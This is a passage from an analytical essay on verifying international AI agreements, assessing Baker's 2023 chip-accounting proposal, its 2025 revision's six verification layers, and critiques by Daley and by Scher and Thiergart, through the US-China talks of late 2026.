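The number of chips needed for a violation will change as algorithms improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. They put results from 38 tests on a single scale and model a system's capability as k × ln(compute) + b, where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Among leading models, b rises by 0.297 a year and k is about 0.168, so the compute needed falls each year by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

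This estimate is very uncertain because it takes k from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and across them the annual improvement ranges from no gain to fiftyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of about threefold and likewise concludes that monitoring would have to expand, or start out broad, to keep catching the same capability.

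If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, so does M, and inspectors must examine about six times as many chips each year. If a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips today and the stock stays at 20 million, inspectors would need to examine 460 chips now, about 2,800 in one year, 16,600 in two years and 99,000 in three. That is still below the IAEA's 140,000 items, but a fourth year would take it to roughly 600,000. Faster chips would lower M further, and Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year.

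A treaty that covered only the largest training runs would avoid most of this growth, because those runs use more chips over time. Shavit thinks those runs may also matter most. But Baker's example of a rule, a limit on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, covers a fixed capability that takes less compute to reach every year. Baker says any compute threshold should ideally change as algorithms improve. Lowering the threshold would keep the rule relevant, but inspectors would then have to look for smaller and smaller runs.

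### Chips that nobody declared

Sampling works only on declared chips. If a government declares a chip and later moves it to a secret site, inspectors may ask for that chip and find it missing, but they can't ask for a chip that was never declared. If a government hid 100,000 undeclared chips, inspectors could examine all 20 million declared ones without finding any evidence of the hidden ones. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centers and chip collections as a separate task from checking declared ones.

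Baker's 2023 scheme aims to make undeclared chips impossible. A chip at a secret site must have come from secret production or from a declared place, and the scheme has measures against both. This reasoning is sound for chips made after the system begins, but not for older chips that their owners leave out of the first declaration. Public sales estimates are too imprecise to reveal 100,000 missing chips in a total of 20 million, a difference of only 0.5 percent. Manufacturers' records would be better evidence, but they may not show where a chip went after its first sale.

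Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought AI chips into China with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. The smugglers were evading American export controls, and no international inspectors were keeping accounts of the chips, so this doesn't test Baker's scheme. It does mean that a first declaration would have to include large numbers of chips whose owners have good reason to hide them.

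Countries would have to use satellites and other intelligence to find anything left out of the declaration, and high electricity use could help reveal it. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, and a data center typically uses about twice as much power as its chips alone, so a secret site with 100,000 chips would need about 200 megawatts. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold each year, after two years a developer could reach the same capability with about 2,800 chips and less than 6 megawatts, which would be much easier to hide.

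## How well has the argument held up since 2023?

Even if a tip led inspectors to a hidden data center, they might struggle to prove what it had been used for. Centrifuges that make weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles, which nuclear inspectors can sample for. Baker concedes that AI has no obvious equivalent to this sampling. If a government removed the chips before AI inspectors arrived, they might find only an empty building with a large power supply.

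Baker admits two more differences that make AI agreements harder. Nuclear arms control offers no precedent for checking what software a chip has run. Nuclear negotiators also had clear demonstrations of the danger, whereas some AI risks were still speculative in 2023. A shock could change that, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest that a terrorist attack using AI, or a narrowly avoided crisis, might have a similar effect.

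### Obstacles taken one at a time

Baker's test of whether an obstacle is manageable allows a different precedent for each obstacle. This is a weakness because the precedents involve very different inspections, though this criticism is inferred from the test's design and not drawn from published work. American and Soviet inspectors visited missile bases, but only occasionally and mostly to count and measure. The IAEA inspects more often and more closely, but mainly at civilian plants in states without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty between rivals might need frequent, technically demanding inspections at sites that matter to national security, a combination that the treaties between Washington and Moscow never required.

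Easing one obstacle can also ease others. Baker notes that a modest first system would let governments learn, while the stakes were low, that inspections do little harm. That could reduce their worries about cost and secrecy as well as the legal barriers. The nuclear cases don't show which effect would be larger for AI.

The test also leaves out negotiations that failed, because it counts only systems that governments adopted. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes one such failure. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave each side a chance to spy. The two governments disagreed about other things too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not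 ban underground tests. A list of successful precedents makes such obstacles look easier to manage than they have been.

The report's conclusion also depends on the first preparation, developing private, secure and affordable ways to check hardware. This preparation contains the hardest technical problem, so the conclusion applies only after engineers have solved it.

### The 2025 revision

Baker took up that technical problem in July 2025 with four co-authors. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts in fields including computer security, hardware, machine learning and international relations. Their paper covers AI development and deployment that uses thousands of chips for several months. It begins with the IAEA's distinction between checking that a state's declaration is correct and checking that it is complete, and divides verification into four subgoals:

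- Confirm that developers used their chips in the way they declared.
- Confirm that the declared models, data and code follow the rules.
- Confirm that declared data centers have no large undeclared uses.
- Confirm that nobody has a large hidden collection of chips.

A government that wanted to cheat would choose the subgoal where it was least likely to be caught, so the whole system is only about as reliable as its weakest part. Baker's 2023 chip-accounting scheme mainly serves the last subgoal. Its inspections for tampering support the others but do not establish what a chip computed, so the favorable estimate of inspection costs covers only part of the work of verification.

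The paper proposes six layers of verification, one built into the chips, two using off-chip devices and three relying on people:

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Signed records that a chip makes of its own work | A government that controls the chip may be able to defeat its security |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
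| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical readings | Readings leave a margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees who choose to report violations | A violator may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Employees who reveal violations when questioned | Some people can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted communications and cyber operations | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

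In this paper, each layer is a set of similar methods that could meet all four subgoals without the other layers. Baker's 2023 report used "layer" for any measure that might detect a particular kind of violation. The increase from five layers to six therefore does not mean the newer system is stronger.

### Why chips may not be able to vouch for themselves

On-chip verification would depend mainly on two features. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved low-level software. Confidential Computing lets several parties put encrypted data into an agreed program without showing the data to one another. With these features, a chip could sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a model. This would give inspectors the most direct view of a chip's work, because with the other layers they have to infer it from outside the chip.

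But Baker and colleagues find that these features face severe, unsolved security problems. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel also reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Chip companies have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security. Under an agreement between the United States and China, inspectors might also distrust the company that designed or manufactured the chip.

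A flaw in the hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world's stock of AI chips is several times larger. The paper allows that existing features might prove secure enough, or that better ones could follow over a longer period. Still, the role of mechanisms built into chips has changed greatly since 2023, when Baker's main argument relied on them. They are now one option among six, and probably not the first that governments could use.

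### What the other layers add

Off-chip devices avoid the worst of these problems because engineers can design them for security alone and fit some versions to existing chips. Both governments could examine the same simple, openly published design. Inspectors could analyze the results on a small "trusted cluster" of computers like the one Shavit proposed, while the inspected state controlled what information left the building. Power readings would help inspectors check whether the declared work accounted for all the chips' activity.

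The drawback of off-chip methods is that they are imprecise. If inspectors could account for 95 percent of the activity in a data center with 100,000 chips, the remaining 5 percent would be equivalent to 5,000 chips, which is large-scale use under the paper's definition. Off-chip methods therefore suit rules on the very largest projects better than rules on projects that need only a few thousand chips.

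Methods that rely on people need less preparation. Large AI projects involve many possible witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. An employee might also report an attempt to defeat the sensors or the chips' security features. But these three layers are not fully independent, because keeping a violation within a small, loyal group would weaken all of them. Intelligence agencies might still intercept communications. Baker and colleagues also warn that automation could reduce the number of people who know about a project.

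The paper gives several nuclear methods a smaller role than Baker did in 2023. It treats cameras, satellite images, checks of building designs and inspections of suspected sites as supplements, because they cover too little or a determined government could get around them. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers another reason for caution about inspections of suspected sites. It allows them, but no state had used that power by 2021, according to a source the paper cites.

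Baker and colleagues have kept other findings from the 2023 report. They still rely on random checks of where chips are and who owns them. They cite the report's discussion of disclosed nuclear bases, escorted inspectors and the IAEA's reliance on intelligence tips, and they still expect governments to reject verification that exposes important secrets.

### Limits that buy time

In their 2025 paper, Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about limits on a fixed AI capability, such as the cap on cyberattack skill that Baker gave as an example in 2023. They conclude that preventing violations indefinitely is probably not viable, because better chips and algorithms keep making violations easier.

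Instead, they suggest that verification cover the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could slow the growth of computing power by restricting chip production, and perhaps limit expensive experiments with algorithms. This option, which the paper calls costly, would also require states to accept much wider controls than the chip accounting Baker sketched in 2023.

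### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Mark Daley, a professor and the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that better monitoring can make a treaty harder to negotiate. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. Drawing on Coe and Vaynman's tradeoff between transparency and security, he points out that the evidence needed to check a run could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, or which data centers do military work.

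Daley concludes that a better monitoring system can "narrow the space for agreement." Better AI would help inspectors detect violations, but it would also help them infer other secrets from the same data. A government that feared this would share less, leaving its rival more uncertain about compliance. Opponents of the treaty in the rival country could then demand stricter checks, which would make the first government more worried about spying.

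The main reply to the concern that inspectors could steal a model is confidential checking, in which a trusted cluster could examine the model and release only a yes-or-no answer about compliance. Each answer is a single bit, so even daily answers would amount to 365 bits a year, or fewer than 50 bytes, while a large model's weights can take up terabytes. If the computers are secure, this almost eliminates the risk that inspectors will use the answers to steal the model.

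It is less effective against the inferences that worry Daley. An analyst could use a series of compliance reports to work out when a laboratory ran its experiments, especially by combining them with satellite images, power use and hiring records. Governments would also have to consider what future AI systems might learn from stored data. Daley proposes "filterable" monitoring systems, which would separate evidence of compliance from other secrets and let the inspected party confirm what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have reduced unnecessary disclosure in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says it remains conjecture whether this would work for a whole treaty against a hostile state.

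Daley explains how negotiations could get stuck but does not show that they usually do. Nuclear history also includes the opposite pattern, in which governments accepted more intrusive inspections as they gained experience. Daley's point about the balance of power may be harder to answer. Some nuclear treaties worked partly because both sides accepted rough parity and mutual vulnerability. A country that expects its lead in AI to bring a lasting monopoly has little reason to warn its rivals of its progress, however well verification protects its secrets.

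### Using access in place of technology

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. For example, inspectors could track chips by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras, rather than waiting for chips that can securely report their own locations.

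Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the outside. It could still run models for users efficiently, but it would exchange data too slowly to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing the developer's code. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, although most of the methods they review require years of research.

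Scher and Thiergart's argument weakens Baker's claim that the first preparation is essential, but it assumes that governments strongly want an agreement. It also relies on physical access, which a government worried about spying would resist. Baker's less intrusive alternative, a private method of checking hardware, is meant to reduce that resistance.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains an even simpler substitute. Under this draft treaty, if inspectors can't get enough assurance about how a state is using its chips, the state must switch them off and let inspectors continuously confirm that they stay off. Verifying that a chip is idle is much easier than verifying what it is computing. But the owner loses all use of the chip, including medical research and other harmless work, so governments would probably accept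 this only if they considered the danger extreme.

### Influence and criticism

The clearest evidence of the 2023 report's influence is Baker's own 2025 paper, which cites the report repeatedly, including as its example of research on applying arms control verification to AI.

Other researchers have taken a similar approach, though they may not have drawn on Baker. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology as well as export controls. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University, compared 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties and expects a multilateral AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing inspection systems.

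These wider comparisons include technologies harder to monitor than missiles. Daley cites research by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that contrasts missile silos, which are large and easy to recognize, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI data centers fall between the two, because they are large industrial sites whose chips have many uses. Baker's focus on nuclear arms control leaves out the less encouraging precedent of the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets.

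Direct criticism of Baker's report is scarce. Daley's objection applies to the report, but Daley does not mention it. In *Arms control trigger mechanisms*, Schwab describes AI as lacking "adequate physical inspectability," which conflicts with Baker's view of chips, but the post is about how treaty provisions are triggered and is not intended as a rebuttal of Baker. Some newer technical work does not address the political question. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, assesses whether verification methods are technically feasible but not whether legal, commercial or sovereignty concerns would block them. The absence of a published rebuttal is therefore weak evidence that Baker's political argument is right.

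### The two preparations by December 2026

Researchers have made some progress on the first preparation. The UK AI Security Institute worked with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology, on a pilot that used Confidential Computing to run private safety tests. Developers have also released a limited version of the certificates that record how a chip produced a model. But the pilot involved willing partners, so it does not show that the technology would withstand a hostile government.

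Funding was still small when Baker and colleagues wrote. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on secure devices that monitor or control AI chips, and in 2025 they announced that they expected to grant another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware. By comparison, the organization that monitors nuclear tests spent roughly $100 million on verification in 2020.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspections "currently deployable," though they require a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an earlier judgment that the most demanding form of AI auditing, designed to detect active deception, is not yet feasible.

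Chips that report their locations would reduce the need for visits. Scher and Thiergart describe a method that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it exchanges signals with servers around the world. The method could protect some secrets by revealing only a general area, but it depends on keeping the chip's digital key secure. It would not show what the chip was computing, so requiring it would help with only part of Baker's first preparation.

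The second preparation, an initial verification system that governments can strengthen later, has barely begun between the two leading AI powers. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could help the two governments clear up misunderstandings, as consultative commissions have done under arms control treaties, but it gives neither side the right to inspect the other's chips.

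The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. Even a written commitment would be hard to verify with Baker's scheme, because counting chips does not show who makes a military decision.
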